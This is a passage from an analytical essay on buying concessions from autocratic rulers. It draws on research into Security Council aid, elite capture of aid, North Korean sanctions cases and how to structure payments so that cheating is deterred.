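Kuziemko and Werker did not try to show that aid changed votes, because voting records don't distinguish a vote that aid bought from one the government would have cast anyway. The records also leave out the negotiations before a vote. A sponsor that expects to lose can withdraw its resolution, as happened with the 2003 resolution on invading Iraq, and most resolutions that reach a vote pass unanimously.

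The link that Dreher, Lang and colleagues found between votes and money partly solves this problem. If the United States were merely being generous to Council members, those that voted against it would also have received more. The link could still reflect friendship, since a government that likes the United States may both vote with it and receive its aid. But friendship does not easily explain why unfriendly governments that voted with the United States got IMF and World Bank loans. Henry Gonzalez, a member of Congress, said that the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the Council authorised force against Iraq in November 1990.

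Payers also punish governments that refuse, as when the United States cut aid to Yemen for not supporting the use of force against Iraq. A vote is easy to reward or punish because it is public and the government cannot take it back. Most other concessions a payer might want to buy are neither public nor irreversible.

In a 2009 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no clear evidence that the money also buys broader loyalty. They measured how closely each country's military alliances resembled those of the United States, on a scale that in practice ran from about −0.4 to 1. Council members moved 0.01 closer to the United States than other countries did. This difference was statistically significant, but not when they compared members only with similar non-members. Members also shifted slightly towards voting with the United States in the General Assembly, but this could easily have been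 chance.

The null result on alliances is fairly informative, because the estimate is precise enough to make any shift larger than about 0.03 unlikely, and that is a tenth of the typical difference between countries. But alliances are a poor measure of the effects of a two-year payment, because they change only when a government signs or leaves a treaty. General Assembly votes change more easily. Kuziemko and Werker describe earlier research on aid and those votes as mixed, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite a later study that found American aid did buy them. Meyer and Wesseler's estimate of aid's effect on alignment is also small enough that a study of a few hundred Council terms could miss it.

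These findings are compatible. The United States appears to get the votes it pays for and little else, as the model predicts. A ruler who sells one vote has no reason to give away the next, so a payer cannot count on a bargain to turn an autocrat into a friend.

### What happens to the citizens

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that members' income per head grew by an average of 5.2 percent between the year of their election and four years later, two years after they had left the Council. In countries outside the Council, it grew by 8.7 percent over four years. Members also became slightly less democratic while other countries became slightly more so, and members' restrictions on the press increased by 3.1 points more than other countries' on a 100-point scale. The paper's summary describes the difference in growth as a 3.5 percent contraction relative to other countries, which means that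 members' economies grew more slowly, not that they shrank.

Larger countries win more seats, so this comparison could reflect other differences between members and non-members. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore matched each member with the four non-members closest to it in population, income per head and level of democracy, and compared their changes over the same length of time. They then repeated the comparison separately for democracies and non-democracies, which gave these estimates of a seat's effect after four years.

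| Effect of a seat | All members | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per head (percentage points) | −2.5 | +0.7 | −5.0 |
| Democracy score (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.020 | +0.021 | −0.055 |
| Press restrictions (scale of 0 to 100) | +2.6 | −0.2 | +5.8 |

All three effects are statistically significant in non-democracies, and none is in democracies. The estimates for non-democracies are still rough. The data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points of growth.

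Selectorate theory offers an explanation. A ruler who relies on a small coalition needs money to pay his supporters, and normally gets some of it by taxing people who work. People work more productively if they can speak, meet and read a free press, but those freedoms also help them organise against him. Money that does not depend on the population's work, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call easy money, lets the ruler suppress these freedoms and still pay his supporters. The economy suffers, but he depends on it less. A democratic leader cannot do this, because she needs the votes of millions of people who would lose from it.

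The results are weaker than the table suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of a seat while holding other factors constant. The loss of growth in autocracies appeared in all three versions and ranged from about 4 to 7 percentage points. But the difference in growth between democracies and autocracies was statistically weak in one version and not significant in the other two. The decline in democracy disappeared when they compared countries only with others in the same region and year.

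Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2014), in *Geopolitics, Aid and Growth*, found a further weakness in the original analysis, which treated each year of a country's history as separate evidence even though a country that grows slowly in one year will often grow slowly in the next. When they allowed for this and left out high-income countries, the effect of a seat on growth was no longer significant. In their data, income per head grew by 1.8 percent a year in countries that never served on the Council, by 1.25 percent in future members before their term, and by 1.06 percent during it. Most of the gap therefore existed before the members joined the Council. Comparing members with similar countries should remove some of this difference, but only if population, income and democracy capture the reasons for it.

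Membership may also bring citizens some benefits. Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, associate it with greater security and less conflict.

### Whether payment causes the harm

In *Misplaced Blame*, Bashir and Lim (2013) accept that Council members do worse than non-members but deny that aid is the reason. They looked at members whose aid did not rise during their term. If aid caused the harm, these countries should have done about as well as non-members. They still did worse, and the harm was still greatest in non-democracies. Bashir and Lim suggest that membership may make rulers less afraid of international punishment and so more willing to adopt harmful policies. They also suggest that countries heading for trouble may be more likely to win seats, for reasons researchers have not noticed.

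Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that loans, like aid, are easy money for a ruler, who spends the money now and usually leaves a later government to repay it. Nigeria, which joined the Council in 1978, received less aid during this period, but its foreign debt rose from 4 percent of national income in 1976 to 20 percent in 1981. Guyana's debt rose from 149 percent of national income to 238 percent in two years, and a growing share of it was on favourable terms. They found that a seat increased a country's debt over the next four years by an average of about 7 percent of national income. Members whose aid rose borrowed less, as one would expect if aid and loans were two forms of the same payment.

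They also criticised Bashir and Lim for measuring aid by percentage change. An increase from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as 100 percent, though the money is trivial, while a country that starts from zero drops out of the analysis. By this measure, non-members had slightly larger increases in American aid than Council members, which contradicts nearly everything else known about the subject.

The criticism of the measure is convincing, but if the broader reply counts loans, trade favours and lenient treatment as easy money, almost any member that does badly can be said to have received some. A country's debt ratio can also rise because its economy is failing, since governments borrow in a crisis and the same debt is a larger share of a smaller income. A failing economy cannot explain the whole increase in Nigeria, where income per head fell by 19 percent and the debt ratio quintupled, but it may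 explain more of the increase in Guyana.

Direct American aid does seem too small to do the damage. Suppose an autocracy of 20 million people has a national income of $20 billion and a government budget of $3 billion. A typical Council member gets about $17 million a year in extra aid from the United States and the United Nations, which would add about half a percent to the budget. That is too little to let a ruler neglect the economy. Extra borrowing of 7 percent of national income would give him $1.4 billion over four years, or about 12 percent of his budget each year, which could make a real difference. If easy money is the cause, most of it is probably loans and aid from other donors.

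The working paper *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring, 2018) found that aid given for political reasons raises growth less than other aid. Donors often promise money years before they pay it, so the paper followed aid through three consecutive four-year periods. Donors committed the money in the first period and paid most of it in the second, and any effect on growth appeared in the third. An increase in aid equal to 1 percent of national income raised yearly growth by 0.61 percentage points less if the country had spent two years on the Council during the period when donors committed the money than if it had not served.

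For countries that had not served on the Council, the relationship between aid and growth was generally positive. For those that had served two years, it was significantly negative only when aid had increased by more than 3 percent of national income. The result also held in Africa, where rotation makes the selection of members closest to random. In the working paper, the negative effects were larger in autocracies, but these were significant in only some models.

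This is better evidence than the difference between 5.2 and 8.7 percent because it connects the harm to the aid instead of to membership. But it supports only the more modest claim that political aid does less for growth than ordinary aid. Political aid may still do no damage, and the people of the recipient country may be better off with it than with no aid at all. In some tests, Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring also found that a seat reduced growth even without aid, as Bashir and Lim would expect, but the effect disappeared when they controlled for the quality of a country's institutions.

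Political aid may work badly because a donor who wants a vote is in a weak position to insist on how the government spends the money. The working paper cites evidence that the World Bank prepares projects less thoroughly for politically important countries and that the IMF enforces its conditions less strictly. Democracies under IMF programmes normally have to cut their public wage bill, but those on the Security Council have raised it. *Trading favors?* (Perrotta Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård) finds that governments on the Council can more easily use World Bank aid for political favouritism at home. But the World Bank's own evaluations do not generally rate Council members' projects as worse, except when the country was in an economic crisis.

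Bermeo's *Aid is Not Oil*, which covers 1973 to 2010, limits the argument in another way. She found that aid was associated with less democratisation only during the Cold War. Afterwards, many donors wanted recipients to become more democratic and chose forms of aid that a ruler could not easily use to prevent it. Oil revenue, which no donor controls, did not follow the same pattern. This shows that aid need not entrench an autocrat, but it is less reassuring for a payer who is buying a policy. Bermeo found that non-democratic rulers of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change after the Cold War, and such a payer would turn to those rulers.

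### Weighing an agreement against the harm

A payer who buys a concession from an autocrat has to consider the effect on people who took no part in the deal. That effect is uncertain but may be large compared with the payment. In the country of 20 million people, losing 5 percentage points of growth over four years would leave national income about $1 billion a year lower, or $50 a person. If the effect is at the low end of the range, the loss is about $16 a person. If Bashir and Lim are right that something about membership other than the payments causes the loss, a payment outside the Council might cause none.

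In the earlier example, a safety agreement was worth $10 a year to each person in such a country. If the payment caused the full loss of $50, each citizen would be $40 a year worse off. They would break even, on average, if the payer thought there was a one in five chance of this much damage and otherwise none. But if the agreement were also worth $10 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people, the total gain would be $80 billion a year. Someone who adds up gains and losses would go ahead even if the loss of $1 billion were certain.

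Many people would object that a total does not show who bears the losses. The citizens of an autocracy did not choose their ruler, did not agree to the bargain and may be much poorer than most of those who benefit from it. A payer who takes this objection seriously needs a deal that leaves those citizens at least no worse off. That is easier for a safety agreement than for a Council vote, because the agreement gives them some protection, while a vote on a distant war may give them nothing. It is also easier if the concession itself does them little harm, because then the deal only has to offset the effects of the money. If the agreement fails without this country, refusing to pay also harms people, who may include the same citizens.

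Under the model, paying the ruler no more than the minimum price may reduce the harm. At that price, the whole payment compensates supporters for what they lose from the concession. The ruler still has to raise as much as before to keep them loyal, so he depends on the economy just as much. Anything above the minimum is money he gets without relying on the economy. Overpaying may therefore do harm as well as waste money, although no study of Council seats has tested this. Overpayment is also hard to avoid because the size of the ruler's coalition is uncertain.

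Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring found that donors committed almost twice as much project aid to countries on the Council as to other countries, but almost three times as much budget support. Budget support goes into the government's general budget, and is the kind of aid rulers are most free to spend as they choose.

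## Choosing the form of payment

Budget support appeals to a small-coalition ruler because he can turn it into salaries, contracts and gifts for the people who keep him in office. The minimum price is calculated on the assumption that he does this. If the $10 million that compensated 1,000 supporters in the earlier example were spent on a road instead, it would compensate only the few who got the contract to build it.

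The payer also needs to be able to stop paying if the ruler breaks his promise and to justify the payments to her voters, and she does not want him to spend the money on weapons or repression. Seven common forms of payment differ on all of these points.

| Form | Can the ruler pass it to chosen supporters? | Can the payer stop it? | Possible misuse | Will the payer's voters accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
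| Cash | Easily | Only before handing it over | Almost anything | Rarely |
| Budget support | Easily, as salaries and contracts | Between instalments | Frees other money for the army or police | Reluctantly, if the regime is violent |
| Projects | Partly, as contracts and jobs | Until the project is finished | Kickbacks | Usually |
| Sanctions relief | Yes for frozen accounts, less so for trade | Yes, if other countries cooperate | Pays for whatever the sanctions were meant to prevent | It costs them little but can look like a reward for bad behaviour |
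| Market access | Partly, as export licences | Yes, but her own firms lose too | Earns foreign currency | Consumers gain and competing firms object |
| Technology | Partly, as control of the new industry | Future deliveries only | Military use | Depends on the technology |
| Security guarantees | No, they protect the whole regime | At any time, so the ruler may not trust them | Aggression behind a shield | Until they have to fight |

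Cash is the best form of payment for the ruler because he can secretly divide it among his supporters. That secrecy also makes it the worst form for the payer, who cannot see where the money went and would struggle to defend the payment if a newspaper found out. Money that ends up with officials is a failure in ordinary aid, but in an aid-for-policy deal it may be what persuades the ruler's supporters to accept the concession.

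Food aid to North Korea is a small example of this conflict. In an interview by Noland and Bajoria, *Why Sanctions Can Hurt North Korea*, the economist Marcus Noland estimates that only about 10 percent of the aid reached the intended people free of charge. He recommends sending barley and millet, because the elite prefer rice, and shipping them to ports in the poor northeast. A payer who wanted to please the elite would send rice to the capital, but would find it hard to admit this publicly.

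Voters and laws push payers towards funding projects. Corwin (2023), in *Coercive and catalytic strategies for human rights promotion*, cites evidence that people in donor countries dislike close ties with violent regimes. American law forbids aid to governments that consistently commit gross violations of human rights, but makes an exception for aid that directly benefits people in need. Funding for a clinic is much more likely to qualify for this exception than a transfer to the ruler's treasury.

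A payer who can stop a payment may still be unwilling to do so. Donors cut their economic aid to Ethiopia when violence escalated after its 2005 election, but most continued theirs to Kenya after the violence that followed its 2007 election. As Corwin notes, donors often fail to punish governments that matter to them strategically. A payer who has bought a valuable concession faces the same problem, since she may lose it if she stops paying.

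Sanctions relief can even hurt the people it needs to compensate. Nincic points out in *The Logic of Positive Engagement* that sanctions create profits for smugglers and for firms shielded from foreign competition. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's relatives ran smuggling operations and gave politically important groups a share. Open trade would have cost these people money, so Saddam would have had to compensate them another way.

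A security guarantee may benefit all of a ruler's supporters, even though he cannot divide it among them. If a foreign attack would bring him down, everyone in the winning coalition would lose their place, so each of them gains from a promise that prevents the attack. But the ruler has to believe the promise. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, reports that early American offers in the 1993 nuclear dispute with North Korea consisted mostly of promises not to attack, which the previous administration had already made. These offers did not settle the dispute.

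### How much aid ends up offshore

Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked for diverted aid in foreign bank accounts. They combined the dates of World Bank payments with confidential data on how much each country's residents held in foreign banks. Their main sample was the 22 countries most dependent on World Bank aid, which averaged at least 2 percent of each country's GDP a year between 1990 and 2010. They separated 17 havens with legal protections for secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from 28 other financial centres, such as Germany and France.

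In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1 percent of its GDP, its deposits in havens grew by about 3.4 percent more than they otherwise would have. Its deposits in other financial centres did not rise. Haven deposits averaged 2.2 percent of GDP, so the extra growth came to about 0.075 percent of GDP, or 7.5 percent of the aid. Andersen and colleagues also estimated this leakage rate directly and got about 9 percent, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

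The rate depends heavily on how much aid a country gets. In the seven countries where World Bank aid exceeded 3 percent of GDP, the rate was about 15 percent. When Andersen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1 percent, which widened the sample to 46 countries, it fell to about 4 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. A payer should not apply the 7.5 percent figure to a middle-income autocracy that receives little aid.

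The pattern does not seem to come from crises, which could explain it without any theft by bringing in aid and also making rich people move their money abroad. Haven deposits did not rise in the year before the aid arrived, and the result held when Andersen and colleagues left out quarters with wars, coups, natural disasters or financial crises. It also held when they used only the part of the aid they could predict from earlier commitments, though less firmly in the strictest version.

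Local contractors may instead have earned the money honestly and moved it abroad to keep it safe or avoid tax. In that case, the flows should have been largest where local firms won most of the contracts, but they were larger where local firms won fewer. They were also larger in more corrupt and more autocratic countries, and for projects that the World Bank later rated unsatisfactory. These patterns all suggest that elites took the money, but most of the differences are not statistically significant. The data also do not identify who owns the accounts. The owners are almost certainly rich, but they need not belong to the winning coalition.

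The estimate leaves out some of the money that elites may take, including money spent on property and luxury goods or held through shell companies. Leaked records such as the Panama Papers suggest that the shell companies matter. In quarters with aid worth 1 percent of GDP, the number of offshore companies linked to the recipient country rose by 1.1 percent.

Leakage is an inefficient way for a payer to compensate anyone. If supporters received only the 7.5 percent that leaks offshore, the payer would have to give $133 million in aid to get $10 million to them. This overstates the cost, because supporters also earn money from contracts and jobs at home, and the rest of the aid may do some good. A payer who worries about the citizens might accept the extra expense for the good it may do them.

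Funding projects such as dams instead of the general budget may not keep money away from elites either, even if projects seem harder to steal from. Andersen and colleagues found larger flows to havens after aid for investment projects than after aid for government policy programmes.

### The North Korean money at Banco Delta Asia

If a small-coalition ruler cares most about money for his elite, taking away a little of it should hurt him more than the amount suggests. The usual example is Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau. In September 2005 the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* accused it of helping North Korean agencies and front companies launder money and circulate counterfeit dollars. The Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for it. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the Macau authorities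 took over the bank and froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, according to NCNK's *In the News*, a summary by an American group that favours engagement with the country.

The accounts held only about $25 million, but North Korea refused to return to talks on its nuclear programme until it got the money back. In 2006 it test-launched seven missiles and carried out its first nuclear test. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down its Yongbyon reactor, and both sides understood that they would settle the matter of the accounts within 60 days, but this took until June. While the money was on its way, North Korea invited nuclear inspectors to visit.

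Some evidence fits the idea that money for elites was what mattered. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Crime-for-Profit Activities* describes how the regime diverts some of its illegal earnings into slush funds that keep senior party members loyal. *Rethinking Economic Sanctions on North Korea* attributes the sanctions' effect partly to their focus on economic networks tied to the regime. A North Korean negotiator reportedly told an American official, "You finally found a way to hurt us" (The Daily Signal, *Debunking Six Myths About North Korean Sanctions*, 2014).

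The size of the sum does not settle the question. Shared among 1,000 supporters, $25 million would be $25,000 each, which is a lot of money in North Korea. But the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the regime made as much as $500 million a year from crime, in which case the accounts held less than three weeks' profit.

North Korea's choice of a bank transfer over cash is more revealing. American officials said that it was free to withdraw the balance in cash, which would have been ideal for paying supporters. Most analysts thought that it insisted on a transfer because it wanted to challenge the Treasury's ruling and get back into the international financial system. At least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their business with North Korea by April 2006. Banco Delta Asia had also been a valuable sales channel for North Korean gold. According to *Banco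 Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea*, the bank bought 9.2 tonnes in three years, which reportedly raised $120 million.

So the case is better evidence that rulers value access to banks than that they value money to pay their elites above everything else. The two are hard to separate because North Korea used the same channels for ordinary trade, crime and whatever it paid its elite. About $7 million of the frozen money was not clearly the regime's, since it was associated with foreign customers of another bank.

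It is also unclear how much the freeze damaged North Korea's economy. 38 North's *How North Korea Evades Financial Sanctions* (2013) reports that the country's trade grew substantially after 2005, as the country turned to cash, barter, gold and intermediaries. In this account, the regime boycotted the talks because it saw the freeze as a hostile act and a breach of a statement the parties had just signed, so it may have objected to the insult as much as to the loss. As Nincic notes, people also tend to value what they stand to lose more than what they might gain, so an offer of $25 million in new money might have achieved much less.

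The case shows two weaknesses of sanctions relief as a payment. First, relief can be hard to deliver. No commercial bank would take the money for fear of the Treasury, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York eventually passed it to Russia's central bank, which sent it to North Korea through a Russian commercial bank. Second, relief can be unpopular even when it costs taxpayers nothing. About $13 million of the money was associated with illegal activities, and six Republican members of Congress asked government auditors whether the transfer had broken American money-laundering laws. In *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands*, Klingner (2007) thought that linking the money to the nuclear talks had set "a dangerous precedent". According to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*, North Korea promised to spend the money on humanitarian and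 educational purposes, but any government can keep such a promise while moving other money out of its schools and hospitals.

### Why governments threaten before they pay

Governments do not always offer payments when both sides could gain from them. Drezner's explanation begins with transaction costs, the costs of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing a deal. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration sold arms to Iranians who claimed influence over the militias holding American hostages in Lebanon. The Americans could count the hostages who came home, but they could not observe whether the Iranians had put any pressure on the militias, so the Iranians could always claim that they had tried.

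Public votes in international organisations avoid this problem. In 1961 the United States agreed to pay for $5 million of airport facilities in Haiti in return for Haiti's vote to expel Cuba from the Organization of American States. Drezner also expects lower transaction costs between democracies, where a free press and an opposition reveal what the government is doing and leaders suffer politically for breaking their word.

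The second obstacle is that a payer who expects more disputes with a country does not want to make it stronger. The other government would rather be paid than threatened, because giving in to threats would weaken it in those disputes, while taking a payment would not. The governments that most prefer inducements are therefore the ones that payers least want to strengthen. Threats also have a financial attraction, because a successful threat costs the payer nothing, while a successful inducement has to be paid.

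Drezner tested part of this argument on 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering aid or threatening to cut it. The United States offered aid in 30 of 51 attempts with democracies and 38 of 140 with other governments. The offers succeeded in 26 of the 30 attempts with democracies (87 percent) and 25 of the 38 with other governments (66 percent). In a simple comparison, that difference is barely significant by the usual test, and it would not have been significant if one more offer to a democracy had failed. The difference held up when Drezner controlled for other factors, such as the size of the demand.

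A success rate of two in three is fairly encouraging for someone who wants to pay an autocrat. The rate probably overstates how well the method works, because governments are less likely to make offers they expect to fail. It also measures whether the United States got a concession, not whether the concession lasted.

A South Korean case illustrates the role of threats. In 1975 South Korea, then an autocracy and an American ally, was trying to develop nuclear weapons. It hinted that it would accept a payment to stop, and asked for $1.5 billion in loans for its conventional forces. The United States refused. Its earlier payments had given it support it could withdraw, and it threatened to withhold about $500 million in loans and guarantees for nuclear power, among other things. South Korea then cancelled its purchase of a plant that could have produced material for bombs.

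With North Korea in 1993 and 1994, the United States had no aid or trade to cut off. It spent a year and a half threatening wider sanctions, then offered a package worth an estimated $5 billion, made up of two nuclear power reactors, fuel oil and better economic relations, in exchange for an end to the weapons programme. By the time Drezner wrote, the United States had held back some of the oil and kept its trade barriers, and North Korea was threatening to restart the programme.

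Researchers who favour inducements reply that the alternative is often worse. In *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, Bekaj (2025) puts the success rate of sanctions alone at 20 to 30 percent and argues for combining them with inducements and verification. This figure is not comparable with Drezner's 66 percent, which covers many kinds of demands. Giving up a nuclear programme is an unusually large concession, and Haass and O'Sullivan, as cited in a review by Elliott, conclude that engagement is mostly useful for achieving modest goals.

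Nincic thinks that the ruler's position at home matters more than his relations with the payer, and that inducements work best on a ruler whose hold on power is weakening and who needs new supporters. The United States gave Iraq $1.1 billion in credit guarantees in 1988 and again in 1989, when Saddam Hussein was secure, and he went on developing weapons and invaded Kuwait. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi faced 30 percent unemployment and growing unrest by the late 1990s. He accepted responsibility for the bombing of an American airliner in return for an end to UN sanctions, and then gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

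Selectorate theory makes this plausible, since a ruler who has run out of money for his supporters needs the payment more. But the two cases also differ in what the payer asked for. The credits to Iraq were meant to encourage better behaviour in general, while the offer to Libya set specific terms. The Iraqi credits therefore don't meet Drezner's definition of an inducement, which requires a specific concession in return. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 may also have frightened Gaddafi, although Nincic points out that the negotiations began years earlier.

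### Paying with technology that has military uses

Rulers find technology, such as the reactors promised to North Korea, an especially attractive form of payment. Nincic cites research showing that most recipients are keen to get it. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, as nuclear reactors and advanced AI chips do. Paying with dual-use technology can therefore help the ruler break the agreement.

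The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann made the best-known case that civilian nuclear help can help spread nuclear weapons in 2009, using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Civilian help trains scientists and supplies equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and more tempting if a crisis comes later. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

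Critics doubt that the civilian help was the cause. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, so the ambition may have led to the agreement instead of the other way round. The danger also depends on the type of technology. Matthew Kroenig's research attributes it mainly to transfers of sensitive technology, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, which bring a country much closer to a bomb than a power station does.

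Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes also restrain the countries that run them. The programmes attract attention from foreign intelligence agencies and make sanctions more painful, because these countries depend on imported fuel and equipment. South Korea fits this argument. It planned to get more than 60 percent of its electricity from nuclear power by 2000 and could not easily do so without American help, which made the American threat in 1975 so effective.

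Petrovics (2018) accepts that inducements may increase a country's nuclear capability but finds that they do more to weaken its motive for building a bomb, because an offer of cooperation signals that the payer is less of a threat. The largest effect came from nuclear cooperation agreements with a rival. This is encouraging for a payer dealing with an adversary, but the effect depends on the ruler wanting the weapon mainly for protection. If he wants it for conquest or prestige, he gains capability without losing his motive.

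A payer can reduce the danger by supplying goods that the ruler uses up. Nincic cites evidence that such goods preserve the payer's influence because the recipient keeps needing more, while equipment that lets him make the product himself preserves the least influence. The North Korean package contained both kinds. The fuel oil had to be replaced as it was used, but a finished reactor would have stayed in North Korea whatever its government did next. By the same logic, a payer who wants to help with nuclear power should sell reactor fuel and keep the enrichment plant at home.

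## Timing payments and catching cheating

When two governments strike a bargain, whichever performs second can cheat. If the ruler closes his weapons plant first, the payer can keep her money, and if she pays first, he can keep the plant. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from the deal, but each can see that the other will later have a reason to break it. A payer who sells the ruler fuel has some hold on him because she can always withhold the next delivery.

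Dividing the exchange into small steps makes cheating less tempting. Suppose a payer offers a ruler $500 million to close ten plants. If she pays it all upfront, he can take the money and close nothing. If she pays $50 million after each closure, neither side can lose more than one plant or one payment, and whoever cheats gives up the remaining steps. The last step is still a problem because cheating on it forfeits no later exchange. A ruler who expects the payer to cheat him over the tenth plant has no later payment to protect when he reaches the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. A yearly payment with no fixed end avoids this problem, which is one reason to follow Kapstein's advice to treat side payments as a flow.

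### How large the yearly payment has to be

Suppose the payer gives the ruler *a* dollars at the start of each year, and complying costs him *c* dollars a year, mostly in compensation for his supporters. If he cheats, he saves *c* a year, but the payer finds out after *L* years, the detection lag, and stops paying for good. As before, *δ* is the present value of a dollar due next year, but it now includes the ruler's chance of still being in office. If a ruler has a 90 percent chance of staying in office through the year, and would value next year's dollar at 89 cents if he were sure of staying, his *δ* is about 0.8.

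Complying for ever is worth (a − c)/(1 − δ) to him. Cheating is worth L years of payments without the cost, or a(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). He complies if the first is at least as large as the second, which means that a − c must be at least a − aδ^L. This simplifies to:

a ≥ c/δ^L

If the payer could detect cheating at once, L would be zero and she would only have to pay c, the minimum price. Anything above that is the cost of slow detection. For a concession that costs the ruler $50 million a year, the required payments are:

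| Detection lag | Yearly payment if δ = 0.8 | Yearly payment if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1 year | $62.5 million | $100 million |
| 3 years | $98 million | $400 million |
| 5 years | $153 million | $1.6 billion |

A ruler who may not last long is therefore expensive to keep from cheating, even if he is eager to sell. Slow detection makes him much more expensive, because he discounts the punishment once for every year of delay. With δ at 0.8, cutting the detection lag from three years to one saves the payer about $35 million a year, so she could spend up to that much on better inspections.

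With a three-year lag in detecting cheating, an honest ruler receives $98 million a year for a concession that costs him $50 million. The other $48 million is the kind of easy money that may harm his citizens. The payer can avoid giving him this profit by holding back each year's payment until she has had time to check. The payment still has to be $98 million, because money that arrives three years later is worth only about half its face value to him. It then just covers his costs, and a ruler who cheats collects nothing. The disadvantage is that the ruler has to find $150 million for his supporters before the first payment arrives, and trust the payer to send it.

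A payer can pay the ruler less if she can also punish him when she catches him cheating. If she can impose a single loss of F dollars, for example by freezing his accounts, the required yearly payment falls by (1 − δ)F. With δ at 0.8, being able to impose a $100 million loss reduces the payment by $20 million a year.

The formula treats the gain from cheating as a steady saving, but three years of secret work might produce a finished weapon that the ruler values more than all future payments, in which case stopping the money would come too late. The formula also assumes that the payer will stop paying once she catches him cheating. If the ruler thinks she will do so only with probability q, he complies only if a is at least c/(qδ^L). With a one-year lag, an even chance that she will keep paying after catching him doubles the required payment from $62.5 million to $125 million.

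### Whether payers carry out the threat

The World Bank has long made this threat. It lends to governments on conditions, such as changes in economic policy, and can withhold the rest of the money if they fail to meet them. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* models the relationship as a game in which donor and recipient each try to get the most out of the aid and its conditions. The model predicts that governments will generally breach the conditions without penalty unless the losers from a reform are compensated or the reform proves worthwhile. African experience fits this prediction. The donors' recommendations were credible in Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana, where the losers were compensated and policies on investment and exports were consistent. This supports the idea behind the minimum price, though the losers from an economic reform are not always members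 of the winning coalition.

In *Take the Money and Run*, Girod and Tobin (2016) used the World Bank's compliance records from 1964 to 2010 and found that a government's other sources of income help explain whether it meets the Bank's conditions. A government that wants foreign investment has a reason to comply, because doing so reassures investors. One that relies on income from oil or minerals has less need of investors or the Bank. Girod and Tobin also point out that many strategically important countries comply and many unimportant ones do not, which suggests that donors' reluctance to punish important governments is not the main problem.

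If good conduct also brings the ruler b dollars a year from investors, and he would lose that money too when the payer caught him, the payer only has to contribute c/δ^L − b. With $20 million a year from investors, the payment for a one-year lag falls from $62.5 million to $42.5 million. Girod and Tobin conclude that donors can get compliance for reasons unrelated to the promise of more aid. This helps a payer dealing with a ruler who needs foreign capital, but it also means that a high rate of compliance does not prove that the threat to withhold aid works.

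The records may be too favourable. Malik and Stone argue that World Bank officials have professional reasons to exaggerate how well their projects perform. They also write that when the Bank withholds money from projects that fall short, well-connected multinational firms lobby to have it released. The lobbying works because the US and Japanese governments respond to business interests and have informal influence over the Bank. A payer who pays through projects should expect the same problem, since her own contractors will want the payments to continue.

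Rivalry between payers can further weaken the threat to stop paying. Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) re-examined the effect of aid on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Earlier research had found a small positive effect, and Dunning showed that it was confined to the years after the Cold War. He argues that Western governments could not credibly threaten to cut aid to undemocratic rulers while competing with the Soviet Union, but could once it was gone. Much else changed in Africa at the same time, including the loss of Soviet support for some of its rulers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a more credible threat from the effects of these other changes. Bermeo's finding that strategically important autocrats could still use aid to resist change after the Cold War suggests that the threat became more credible only where the donor could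 do without the recipient.

A rival willing to fund the ruler after he is caught raises the required payment by the amount of its offer. If the rival would give him r dollars a year, being caught costs him only a − r, so the payment must be at least r + c/δ^L. With a one-year lag, a rival offer of $40 million a year would raise the minimum payment from $62.5 million to $102.5 million.

China now offers many governments an alternative to the World Bank. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the Bank set 15 percent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Clarke and Dolan (2020) found no effect of Chinese aid on how strict the conditions were. Watkins, in *Undermining conditionality?* (2022), linked Chinese development finance to weaker compliance with World Bank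 project agreements. Weaker compliance is a different problem from fewer conditions. A payer who studies only compliance could miss that she is asking for less, because governments find it easy to comply with undemanding conditions.

### Who broke the Agreed Framework

The World Bank can lend a little at a time, but some concessions and payments come in large pieces. For example, the United States offered North Korea reactors and fuel oil, which led to the Agreed Framework in October 1994. Under it, North Korea would freeze a small reactor and a plutonium extraction plant at its Yongbyon complex and stop building two larger reactors. The small reactor could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Lawrence reports in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) that with the larger ones, the country could have made about thirty.

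In return, a consortium led by the United States would build two light-water reactors, the first by a target date of 2003. After a first delivery of heavy fuel oil, which NTI puts at 150,000 tons, it would supply 500,000 tons a year until the reactors were ready. Light-water reactors run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import. They also have to be shut down before their fuel can be removed, and satellites can detect the shutdown.

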